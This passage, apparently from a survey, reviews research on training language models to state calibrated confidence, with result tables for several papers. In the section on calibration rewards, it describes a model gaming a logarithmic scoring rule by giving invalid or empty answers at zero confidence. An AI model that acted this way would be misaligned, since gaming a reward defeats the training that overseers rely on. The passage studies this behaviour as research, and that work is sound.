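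The set-up makes this number look smaller than it might be elsewhere. A thousand examples from 16 datasets is an average of about 60 from each, a very different training set from a thousand trivia questions. (Steyvers and colleagues provide evidence on training stated confidence with one source or several.) Kapoor and colleagues also held out 2,000 graded examples to fit a temperature-scaling correction. These came from the training mix, not from MMLU, so the test was still one of transfer, but they add to the number of examples that had to be graded.

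GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open answers imperfectly. On five MMLU subjects, its estimate of the model's accuracy differed from a human's by 8.7 points on average. In anatomy and elementary mathematics, the difference was 14.8 points. An ECE near 0.10 measured with this grader therefore doesn't show that the probabilities would be equally close to human grades.

### What the estimators learned

A thousand examples might teach an estimator only which topics the model tends to get wrong. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by keeping the grades in the training data but replacing every answer with an incorrect option. Because the estimator never sees the graded answer, it can't learn what a right answer looks like and can only relate the grades to the content of the question.

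The estimator trained without the real answers did about as well as the probe, so much of the probe's performance could come from recognising hard questions. The LoRA + Prompt estimator trained on the real answers did much better, which means it had also learned to judge whether an answer fits its question. This matters for transfer because an estimator that learned to check answers in science could also check them in law.

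The estimators did not depend on self-knowledge either. An estimator built on Mistral 7B ranked LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than one built on LLaMA-2 7B itself. A classifier using general-purpose sentence embeddings, with no access to the answering model's activations, was competitive with the probe. A developer can therefore use one strong model to assess the answers of several others. But these results weaken the case for treating the data curve as evidence about stated confidence, because they leave open whether the answering model can report its own doubts while answering.

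### New subjects, formats and tasks

The training data had almost no questions about social sciences such as economics and sociology, which make up a substantial part of MMLU. The LoRA + Prompt estimator did about as well on social science questions as on the sciences and humanities. This is decent evidence of transfer to a new subject, but the questions were still exam questions with short factual answers, and commonsense datasets in the training mix overlap with everyday social knowledge.

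Transfer between answer formats was harder. Kapoor and colleagues trained estimators on multiple-choice answers and tested them on open ones, then did the reverse. Transfer from open answers to multiple choice worked better. In the other direction, the probe did not generalise well, but LoRA + Prompt did almost as well as it did without the change of format, and it beat a probe trained on open answers.

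The experiments don't settle why transfer between multiple-choice and open answers differs by direction. One likely reason is that a wrong multiple-choice answer is always an option that an examiner wrote, whereas an open answer can be vague, incomplete or nonsensical. An estimator trained only on multiple-choice answers hasn't been trained on these other kinds of mistake. If so, a developer who can grade only one format should choose open answers, even though they cost much more to grade.

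One experiment used *SelfAware*, a dataset that mixes answerable questions with questions that have no known answer. Any definite answer to an unanswerable question should get low confidence. The trained estimator assigned lower probabilities to those answers than the yes/no question did without training, and it stayed calibrated on the answerable questions.

Programming was the test furthest from the training mix, which contained no code. The models wrote Python solutions to 62 easy problems from the *LiveCodeBench* benchmark, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed every test case.

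| Model | Problems solved | ECE, untrained | ECE, LoRA + Prompt | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, LoRA + Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 0.410 | 0.464 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.702 | 0.214 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 0.527 | 0.561 | 0.471 | 0.702 |

Ranking improved for every model, but calibration got worse for two of the three. LLaMA-2 7B solved only two problems, so its AUROC is very uncertain, but its calibration was clearly poor. With accuracy at 3.2%, an ECE of 0.464 is possible only if the average estimate was between 43% and 50%. The estimator had learned something about which programs were better, but it greatly overestimated how often they were correct.

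A change in base rate would produce this split between ranking and scale. Given this split, 1,000 examples may be enough to help a user decide which programs to check, but the probability attached to a program could be wrong by 40 points.

### Newer models and larger training sets

In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025), Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues repeated the LoRA + Prompt method on four newer models. They rebuilt the training data from the same 16 datasets and trained separate estimators for multiple-choice and open answers. They tested on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder set whose questions often have more than four options. Each cell below gives ECE, then AUROC.

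| Model | MMLU, multiple choice | MMLU, open answers | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 / 0.628 | 0.088 / 0.709 | 0.215 / 0.573 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.121 / 0.648 | 0.094 / 0.693 | 0.204 / 0.566 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.082 / 0.565 | 0.108 / 0.682 | 0.178 / 0.543 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.452 / 0.516 | 0.229 / 0.563 | 0.380 / 0.499 |

For three of the models, the results on open answers resemble the original results. On multiple choice, the estimators ranked answers poorly, and on the harder questions ECE roughly doubled while AUROC fell towards chance. The method failed almost completely with Qwen2.5-32B, even on MMLU.

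Khanmohammadi and colleagues searched for the best architecture for their own method but kept the earlier method's published settings, so some of these failures might disappear with better tuning. The Qwen2.5-32B result looks more like a failed training run than a property of the model. Their own method is still a useful comparison because it learned from the same datasets. It nudges the model's final activations in a direction that makes the chosen answer less likely, measures how easily the answer changes, and gives these measurements to a small classifier. On MMLU-Pro its ECE was between 0.042 and 0.046, and its AUROC between 0.679 and 0.778. The same kind of graded data therefore supported much better transfer when the estimator used a different signal, so collecting more examples would not have been the obvious remedy.

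The largest data curve comes from Ni and colleagues, who trained an estimator on up to 567,647 questions from five factual datasets and tested it on five others. It also used LoRA adapters, but it took only the question as input and predicted how often the model would get it right before the model answered. They compared training on correctness alone with a two-stage method. This method first trained the estimator to predict how often 20 sampled answers would agree with the model's main answer, which requires no grades, and then trained it on correctness.

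These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Questions with grades | AUROC in-domain | AUROC out-of-domain | ECE in-domain | ECE out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, written confidence | 0 | 0.672 | 0.671 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Agreement only | 0 | 0.712 | 0.697 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Correctness only | 1,000 | 0.734 | 0.773 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Agreement, then correctness | 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
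| Correctness only | About 560,000 | 0.862 | 0.858 | | |
| Agreement, then correctness | About 560,000 | 0.865 | 0.858 | | |

When the estimator was trained on correctness alone, 1,000 questions were not enough. Out-of-domain AUROC was 0.773, compared with 0.858 on the full dataset. Training on agreement first raised the 1,000-question result to 0.845. Ni and colleagues explain that graded examples both teach the estimator to produce a useful confidence signal and adjust that signal to match accuracy. Once the signal is in place, the adjustment needs few grades.

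This would also account for the other results. The yes/no prompt gave the LoRA + Prompt estimator a better starting point, and 50 examples could be enough for GPT-3 if it already represented difficulty internally. The number of graded examples needed depends heavily on how much the model has already learned from other kinds of training.

The out-of-domain averages are less impressive than they look because they count every question equally, and 43% of the questions come from a single dataset, PopQA, on which the two-stage estimator scored 0.917. On the other four out-of-domain sets it scored between 0.78 and 0.80, compared with 0.82 to 0.88 on the five in-domain sets. The 1,000 training questions also required about 20,000 grades, because the target for each question was the model's success rate over 20 sampled answers. A second language model did the grading, which takes little effort if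 someone has already written a reference answer to each question, but much more in fields where only an expert can recognise a correct answer.

Ni and colleagues then tested the estimators on multiple-choice MMLU questions. This was a larger change, because all ten of their own datasets use open answers and most draw on Wikipedia. Even with more than 560,000 graded questions, the estimator trained only on correctness did worse on MMLU than the two-stage one, although the same amount of data had made the two methods nearly equal on the open factual sets.

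### Evidence from models that write their confidence

None of these later data curves measures stated confidence. Kapoor and colleagues use one set of weights to answer questions and another to estimate whether the answers are correct, and they name doing both with a single model as a goal for future work.

Developers can also correct a model's stated confidence afterwards, but the correction transfers poorly. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) applies temperature scaling to the stated confidence of small models that had no confidence training. Across 14 combinations of model and task, average ECE was 0.157 with a single shared temperature, 0.155 with one temperature per task, and 0.072 with one for each combination. A developer who uses this method therefore needs graded answers from their own model on each new task.

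*ConfTuner* offers more direct evidence. Its training data came only from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that usually take several steps to answer, and each example needed just one graded answer.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the training cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.480 to 0.041. The improvement carried over almost completely to TriviaQA, where ECE fell from 0.190 to 0.039. It was proportionally smaller on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions (0.377 to 0.196), and on school mathematics (0.190 to 0.128). On StrategyQA, where the model must work out the reasoning steps itself, ECE hardly changed (0.147 to 0.139). AUROC also improved across the models, so the training did more than lower every confidence score by the same amount.

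The gains were largest where the new questions most resembled the training questions, so the transfer was narrower than the adapter results suggest. The gains also varied greatly between models. With the same method and training source, Qwen2.5-7B still had an ECE of 0.421 on HotpotQA itself and 0.355 on TriviaQA, and its ECE on school mathematics stayed at 0.130.

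## Tests of transfer across subjects and across ways of asking for confidence

*ConfTuner* trained on a single source, and its gains shrank as the new questions grew less like that source. Steyvers and colleagues trained on three very different sources at once, so that a rule that works for only one subject would earn the model less. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B on three sets of questions:

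- MMLU-Pro, college-level exam questions, most with ten options (2,000 training questions);
- GSM8K, school arithmetic word problems (2,000);
- TriviaQA, which the models answered from memory (800).

Each question's confidence target was the accuracy observed on questions with the same level of agreement among ten sampled answers. On MMLU-Pro, a question with eight matching answers out of ten might have a target of only 35%.

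After GPT-4.1-mini was trained on all three sources together, its ECE on new questions from those sources fell from 0.61 to 0.04 on exams, from 0.75 to 0.06 on arithmetic and from 0.42 to 0.08 on trivia. Its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.67 on exams, from 0.53 to 0.77 on arithmetic and from 0.75 to 0.86 on trivia. Training on each source separately gave similar results, so the sources did not seem to interfere with each other.

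The fall in ECE exaggerates what the model learned. Before training, the model mostly gave confidence levels such as 85%, 90% and 95%. Steyvers and colleagues had also removed many of the questions on which all ten samples agreed, to get more examples of low confidence, and the model got most of the remaining exam and arithmetic questions wrong. On trivia, its most common answer was right for 84% of the original questions but only 56% of those left in the test. A model that always wrote 90% would have an ECE of about 0.06 on the original trivia questions, leaving almost no room for improvement. The AUROC gains are better evidence, because a model can't raise its AUROC by lowering all its confidence levels by the same amount.

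### Three new subjects

Steyvers and colleagues then tested both models on three question sets they had kept out of training. TruthfulQA has 790 questions, each offering the truth and a popular misconception. MetaMedQA has 1,373 clinical questions with six options, including "none of the above" and "I don't know". The legal test used 649 multiple-choice questions from LegalBench, the source of the hearsay example. Each cell gives the score before and after training on the three sources.

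| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 81% → 78% | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 80% → 82% | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 |
| MetaMedQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 69% → 68% | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| MetaMedQA | Llama-3.1-70B | 62% → 62% | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
| LegalBench | GPT-4.1-mini | 58% → 62% | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
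| LegalBench | Llama-3.1-70B | 56% → 52% | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.64 |

AUROC rose in all six cases, though barely for Llama on TruthfulQA. For both models, ECE fell on medicine and law but rose on TruthfulQA. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell by 0.03 on average across the three tests, and nearly all of that came from law, because the rise on TruthfulQA almost cancelled the fall on medicine.

The average also doesn't show why calibration got worse on TruthfulQA. In each row, the ECE and accuracy before training add up to about 0.9, as we would expect if both models wrote about 90% on every subject. They looked well calibrated on TruthfulQA only because the questions were easy enough for their accuracy to be close to 90%. Training made their stated confidence better at ranking the answers but moved it further from the actual accuracy.

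The new error is probably underconfidence. If the training questions resembled the filtered test questions, GPT-4.1-mini answered only about 32% of them correctly, compared with 78% on TruthfulQA. Its confidence did rise on the easier questions. With an ECE of 0.18, its mean confidence on TruthfulQA was within 18 points of its accuracy, and therefore at least 60%.

An experiment with the training target suggests why ranking transferred better than scale. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on agreement without converting it to accuracy, AUROC on the training subjects hardly changed, but ECE was 0.27 higher. The model therefore seems to learn its ranking from agreement and its scale from the conversion, which depends on the training questions. Nothing in the training data would teach the model that eight matching answers out of ten may well warrant more than 35% confidence when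 a question has only two options.

Llama's ECE of 0.08 on law is good, but its AUROC is 0.64, so its confidence scores would not help a lawyer much in choosing which answers to check.

### Training on one source at a time

Steyvers and colleagues also trained on each source alone and tested on the other two. The table gives ECE and then AUROC for GPT-4.1-mini.

| Trained on | Tested on MMLU-Pro | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on TriviaQA |
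|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.41 / 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.05 / 0.68 | 0.16 / 0.61 | 0.04 / 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 0.08 / 0.62 | 0.04 / 0.76 | 0.10 / 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | 0.20 / 0.55 | 0.38 / 0.63 | 0.08 / 0.83 |
| All three | 0.04 / 0.67 | 0.06 / 0.77 | 0.08 / 0.86 |

Training on a different source from the test questions raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average, compared with 0.16 for training on the same source. ECE improved much more, partly because any training that stopped the model from writing 90% would have lowered ECE on these filtered questions.

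Base rates explain some of the differences in ECE. Before training, GPT-4.1-mini answered 30% of the exam questions, 21% of the arithmetic and 49% of the trivia correctly. Exams and arithmetic have similar base rates, and confidence learned on arithmetic was fairly well calibrated on exams. Training on trivia, which had the highest base rate, gave the worst ECE on both other subjects. It also cut arithmetic accuracy from 21% to 6%, which would put the same confidence even further above accuracy. Llama was also poorly calibrated after trivia training, with an ECE of 0.32 on exams and 0.51 on arithmetic.

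A correction to computed confidence can similarly improve its scale much more than its ranking. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) fits such a correction on one factual question set and applies it to another. Across pairs of sets, the correction reduced ECE by an average of 13.9 points but raised AUROC by only 0.2.

MMLU-Pro was the best single training source for GPT-4.1-mini, perhaps because it covers 14 subjects. Training on the mixed set worked about as well on each test as training on that test's own source. But the mixed set included that source, so this doesn't show that exam and arithmetic questions help with trivia. The mixed set was also larger, with 4,800 questions against 2,000 or 800 for the single sources, so any benefit could come from the number of questions rather than their variety. It's plausible that mixing helps, but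 a proper test would train on two sources, test on the third, and keep the number of questions constant.

*ConfTuner* compares two sources of training data more cleanly. It trains Llama-3.1-8B on either HotpotQA, the multi-step factual questions used in its main experiment, or GSM8K. The table gives AUROC.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on HotpotQA | Trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.655 |
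| GSM8K | 0.503 | 0.701 | 0.704 |
| TriviaQA | 0.602 | 0.682 | 0.598 |
| StrategyQA | 0.625 | 0.675 | 0.683 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.543 | 0.574 | 0.582 |

After factual training, the model ranked its arithmetic answers by confidence as well as it did after arithmetic training. Arithmetic training did not improve the ranking on trivia and worsened it on HotpotQA. It still cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.480 to 0.231, so a developer who checked only calibration would have judged the transfer successful.

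GPT-4.1-mini showed the same asymmetry. Arithmetic training lowered its AUROC on trivia from 0.75 to 0.71, while trivia training raised its AUROC on arithmetic from 0.53 to 0.63. One possible reason is that a model trained on arithmetic learns to look for signs of a mistake in the working or the numbers, which would help little with trivia because a false fact can look just like a true one.

### Reasoning and copying

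If so, arithmetic training should transfer better to other reasoning tasks. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* tests this with two small models trained only on GSM8K. It evaluates them on MATH-500, which has harder math problems, and ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% → 57% | 0.473 → 0.178 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
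| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55% → 56% | 0.379 → 0.259 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.2-3B | 65% → 69% | 0.225 → 0.065 | 0.54 → 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52% → 57% | 0.166 → 0.111 | 0.54 → 0.62 |

Llama's confidence ranking transferred to both tests, but Qwen's transferred only to the science test. Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 also rose by 15 points, although the training loss counted only the confidence part of the output. Its average response on MATH-500 grew from 417 to 559 tokens. On GSM8K, it wrote longer responses and checked its work more often when its confidence was low. The accuracy gain on MATH-500 could account for up to half of the 0.295 fall in ECE there.

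A control experiment on GSM8K gives another reason not to rely on ECE alone. Training Llama with the correct confidence labels lowered its ECE from 0.21 to 0.06, and training it with randomly assigned labels lowered it to about 0.11. The random labels therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement, even though they can't have taught the model which questions it tends to get wrong.

*Confidence is Not Universal* compares reasoning tasks with tasks that involve retrieving or copying information. Confidence training transferred within each family, but training on one family made both calibration and accuracy worse on the other.

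The proposed explanation is that a single number has to cover both uncertainty about whether the reasoning is sound and uncertainty about whether the model has found the right evidence. Supervised fine-tuning that treated these as separate quantities was enough to restore transfer between the families. This suggests that the model had usable signals for both, and that transfer had failed because they were forced onto one scale.

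This need not conflict with the good transfer from HotpotQA to arithmetic. In that experiment the model had to recall and combine facts, which already involves reasoning, and Steyvers and colleagues removed the documents that come with TriviaQA. Neither study trained a model to find an answer in a supplied text. Legal work requires both reasoning and searching. Deciding whether Arthur's statement is hearsay takes reasoning, while finding the termination clause in a long contract is mostly a search. Training on one might not help with the other.

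Some evidence counts against a strict division. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) adjusts the confidence that a model conveys through its wording. Calibrating on SQuAD 2.0, where the model looks for answers in a passage, reduced error on MMLU exam questions by an average of 0.36, compared with 0.11 for calibrating on MMLU itself. But the paper measured error with Faithfulness Divergence rather than ECE, and the gains varied widely between models, so this is a weak counterexample.

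### Choosing between two questions

Steyvers and colleagues' second task tests whether the model can rank questions by confidence without using a percentage scale. The model sees two questions, picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly, and then answers both. It is trained to pick the question whose sampled answers agree more with each other.

Two scores measure the choices. The first is how often the model picks the question with higher agreement. The second is how often it picks the question it gets right, counting only pairs in which it gets exactly one right. As with AUROC, random guessing would score 0.5.

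Training on comparisons improved comparisons in new subjects. GPT-4.1-mini's agreement score rose from 0.59 to 0.68 on TruthfulQA, from 0.67 to 0.75 on medicine and from 0.55 to 0.58 on law. Its correctness score rose on TruthfulQA and medicine but fell from 0.70 to 0.66 on law.

The improvement did not carry over to written percentages. The next table gives ECE and then AUROC for GPT-4.1-mini's written confidence after each kind of training.

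| Training | TruthfulQA | MetaMedQA | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 / 0.67 | 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.33 / 0.58 |
| Rating single answers | 0.18 / 0.73 | 0.18 / 0.75 | 0.20 / 0.63 |
| Comparing questions | 0.13 / 0.63 | 0.27 / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.58 |
| Both | 0.13 / 0.76 | 0.15 / 0.79 | 0.15 / 0.66 |

Training on ratings did not improve comparisons either. The agreement score stayed at 0.67 on medicine and fell slightly on the other two tests, from 0.59 to 0.57 and from 0.55 to 0.50.

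Training on both tasks gave better written confidence than training on ratings alone, in all three subjects and on both measures. But ECE on TruthfulQA was still higher than before any training, and accuracy there had dropped from 81% to 75%. If the model was underconfident, the drop in accuracy alone would have lowered its ECE. Joint training also used more examples, although they came from the same questions.

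For Llama, joint training cut ECE to 0.05 on medicine and 0.03 on law, the best calibration either model reached in a new subject. It did not help on TruthfulQA, where ECE stayed at 0.18 and AUROC fell to 0.63. It also did not help Llama with comparisons. Across the three new subjects, Llama's combined agreement score was 0.69 after training on comparisons alone and 0.66 after joint training, whereas GPT-4.1-mini's rose from 0.67 to 0.73.

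### Separate routines or an untrained format

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn rating and comparing as separate routines rather than as two ways of expressing one uncertainty signal. They expected comparison training to leave ECE unchanged, because it includes no confidence numbers. They were more surprised that AUROC did not improve, since a model that can better tell which questions are hard should also give ratings that rank its answers better.

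A simpler explanation is that neither kind of training changes how the model responds in the other format. Even if comparison training gave GPT-4.1-mini a sharper internal signal, the signal would hardly show in its ratings if the model still habitually wrote 90% after almost every answer. The failure would then be in the written output, and explaining it wouldn't require separate routines.

The two tasks also differ in timing, since the model rates an answer after writing it but chooses between two questions before answering either. When *ConfTuner* asked its trained Llama-3.1-8B for confidence before the answer instead of after, average ECE rose from 0.108 to 0.177 and AUROC fell from 0.674 to 0.643, so part of the useful signal comes from the finished answer. *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2026) likewise attributes its calibration gains to making stated confidence depend more on the model's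 own answer. A model that has learned to judge finished answers therefore has less information to use in the comparison task.

Some of Steyvers and colleagues' results support the simpler explanation. On the subjects used in training, comparison training raised the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's ratings from 0.52 to 0.60 on exams and from 0.75 to 0.78 on trivia, but barely changed ECE. This pattern would occur if the two tasks shared a signal but comparison training left the number scale untrained. Rating training raised the correctness score for comparisons from 0.66 to 0.74 on medicine and from 0.70 to 0.74 on law, although the score fell on TruthfulQA and the paper reports no overall change. The benefit of joint training for written confidence is also easier to explain if the tasks share something.

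Llama's results fit this account less well. Comparison training lowered the AUROC of its trivia ratings from 0.73 to 0.67, and joint training made its comparisons worse. An untrained format would explain why a skill fails to transfer, but not why training on one task harms performance on the other.

Confidence training transfers better when the format changes less. *ConfTuner* trained a Llama model to give numerical confidence, then tested it on rating its answers as high, medium or low. Its average AUROC with these words was 0.651, compared with 0.572 for the untrained model using the same words and 0.674 for the trained model using numbers. The new task was close to the training task because the prompt defined each word as a range of percentages and the rating still came after the answer.

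When the prompt asked the trained model only to express its uncertainty, the model wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain", which GPT-4o converted into percentages. These percentages separated correct from incorrect answers slightly better than the model's written numbers did, with an average AUROC of 0.682. They were less well calibrated than the written numbers, with an ECE of 0.148 compared with 0.108, but better calibrated than the untrained model's phrases, which had an ECE of 0.191.

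A model could also hold related signals that overlap only in part. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trains probes to predict self-verification on two question sets, TriviaQA and MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The probe trained on MNLI reached an AUROC of 0.934 on TriviaQA, but the probe trained on TriviaQA reached only 0.587 on MNLI. Transfer in one direction therefore doesn't imply transfer in the other, though these results compare question sets rather than ways of asking for confidence.

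A fairly small experiment could help decide between the two explanations. Researchers could train a model on comparisons, then add a few dozen rated answers, enough to teach it the percentage scale but too few to teach it much about which answers are wrong. They would give the same rated answers to a model without comparison training. If the comparison-trained model then ranked its legal answers better than the other model did, the two tasks would have to share a signal.

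## Reinforcement learning experiments with calibration rewards

Most of the models in the last two sections learned to copy target numbers. Reinforcement learning instead lets a model try different confidence levels and rewards those that fit the outcome. Damani and colleagues developed RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which trains answers and stated confidence together. Later papers use it as their main point of comparison. On new subjects, the trained model's stated confidence ranked answers better than a separately trained classifier did, but the percentages were often far from the model's actual accuracy. Experiments from 2026 found the same weakness in other settings.

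### The reward

An RLCR model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Written as a formula, the reward described earlier is

**reward = grade − (confidence − grade)²**

where the grade is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 |
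| 30% | 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 | 0 − 0.09 = −0.09 |

Raising the confidence from 30% to 90% increases the reward by 0.48 if the answer is right and reduces it by 0.72 if it is wrong. The change therefore raises the expected reward only when the answer has more than a 60% chance of being right.

A model might seem able to cheat by giving an answer it knows is wrong and marking it 0%, which incurs no confidence penalty at all. Damani and colleagues prove that this never pays. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the expected reward works out as

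*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The first part of the theorem is that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the second part follows: the model earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns nothing.

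Some proper scoring rules lack this second property. With a logarithmic rule, the penalty at stated confidence *q* is −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. If a right answer also gets a bonus of 1, a model that honestly reports its chance *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is −0.31 at a 30% chance and still −0.07 at 60%. A deliberate mistake marked 0% gets a reward of zero, so it beats any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. A bigger bonus would lower this threshold but never remove it, because the penalty on a right answer grows without limit as its stated confidence approaches zero. The squared penalty can't exceed 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough to remove the threshold.

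Damani and colleagues compared squared and logarithmic penalties in a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to give an invalid answer, −1, with zero confidence. With the squared penalty, the model predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had an expected calibration error of 0.02. With the logarithmic penalty, it answered −1 almost every time, so it had perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

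This did not happen on HotpotQA, the set of multi-step factual questions. The logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy there, against 62.1% for the squared one, and was equally well calibrated on new subjects. The model probably avoided the failure because it would have had to discover the cheat on HotpotQA, whereas the prompt for the guessing game offered it outright. Training on HotpotQA did collapse when the correctness reward was removed, and the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

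### Training on HotpotQA

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that had only been pretrained, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third had one, and a third had neither, so the model had to notice when evidence was missing. They also trained the same model with correctness-only reinforcement learning (RLVR), then trained a second full copy of Qwen2.5-7B as a classifier to estimate confidence by predicting which of the RLVR model's answers were right. Using this classifier doubles the cost of running the system.

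| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six new sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's AUROC was almost the same on the new sets as on HotpotQA, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.58. RLCR's lead over the classifier is therefore much clearer in ranking than in calibration, where its ECE is only 0.03 lower. A second classifier, trained with a squared-error loss, had an ECE of 0.33 on the new sets, so the two classifiers differ more in calibration than RLCR and the better classifier do.

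The average of 0.21 covers six very different results. The table gives the ECE of each method and, in the last column, RLCR's AUROC.

| Test | RLCR accuracy | Base | RLVR | Classifier | RLCR | RLCR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
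| GPQA (graduate science) | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Calibration transferred almost completely to TriviaQA, but RLCR made it much worse on CommonsenseQA. Damani and colleagues point out that the RLVR model states 85% to 100% confidence on every subject, which happens to be about right where 90% of the answers are correct. By the same coincidence, GPT-4.1-mini looked well calibrated on TruthfulQA before Steyvers and colleagues trained it.

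RLCR was mostly overconfident on the hardest set, SimpleQA, and mostly underconfident on the easiest, CommonsenseQA. Its accuracy on SimpleQA was 12.1%, so its ECE of 0.34 must come mostly from overconfidence. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 91.3%, so its ECE of 0.30 there must come mostly from underconfidence. These figures also imply that the model's mean confidence was at most 46% on SimpleQA and at least 61% on CommonsenseQA. The model was more confident on the easier questions, but by less than the 79-point difference in accuracy.

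RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 across the six sets is barely better than the 0.23 it would have scored by writing 50% after every answer. With that constant answer, the ECE on each set would be the distance between the model's accuracy and 50%. RLCR's Brier score is slightly stronger evidence that something useful transferred, at 0.21 against 0.25 for the constant, and its AUROC of 0.68 is the strongest.

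Damani and colleagues also tested for overconfidence by sampling several responses to each question and adding up the confidence given to each different answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. The total clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on other datasets, though by less than it did for the RLVR model. A developer could run this check on a new subject before grading any answers, but it would not detect underconfidence.

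### Training on mathematics

The second training set had 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics questions. Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. They also left out problems that LLaMA-8B, another model of about the same size, solved more than 70% of the time. They tested on three mathematics sets and five sets from other subjects.

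| Model | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Five new sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| RLVR with classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| RLCR after a supervised warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 |

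Plain RLCR transferred less well from mathematics than from HotpotQA. After training on mathematics, its ECE was 0.54 on SimpleQA, 0.34 on CommonsenseQA, 0.18 on HotpotQA, and 0.10 on both TriviaQA and GPQA. Always writing 50% would have given an average ECE of about 0.20 and a Brier score of 0.25, both better than RLCR's 0.25 and 0.28. This weak transfer agrees with the earlier experiments in which arithmetic training helped little with trivia.

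The warm-up was meant to improve the written analyses, which tended to be generic on mathematics. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote step-by-step checks of 500 solutions by the base model, without confidence numbers. Qwen2.5-7B learned to imitate these checks before reinforcement learning began. On the new subjects, ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%.

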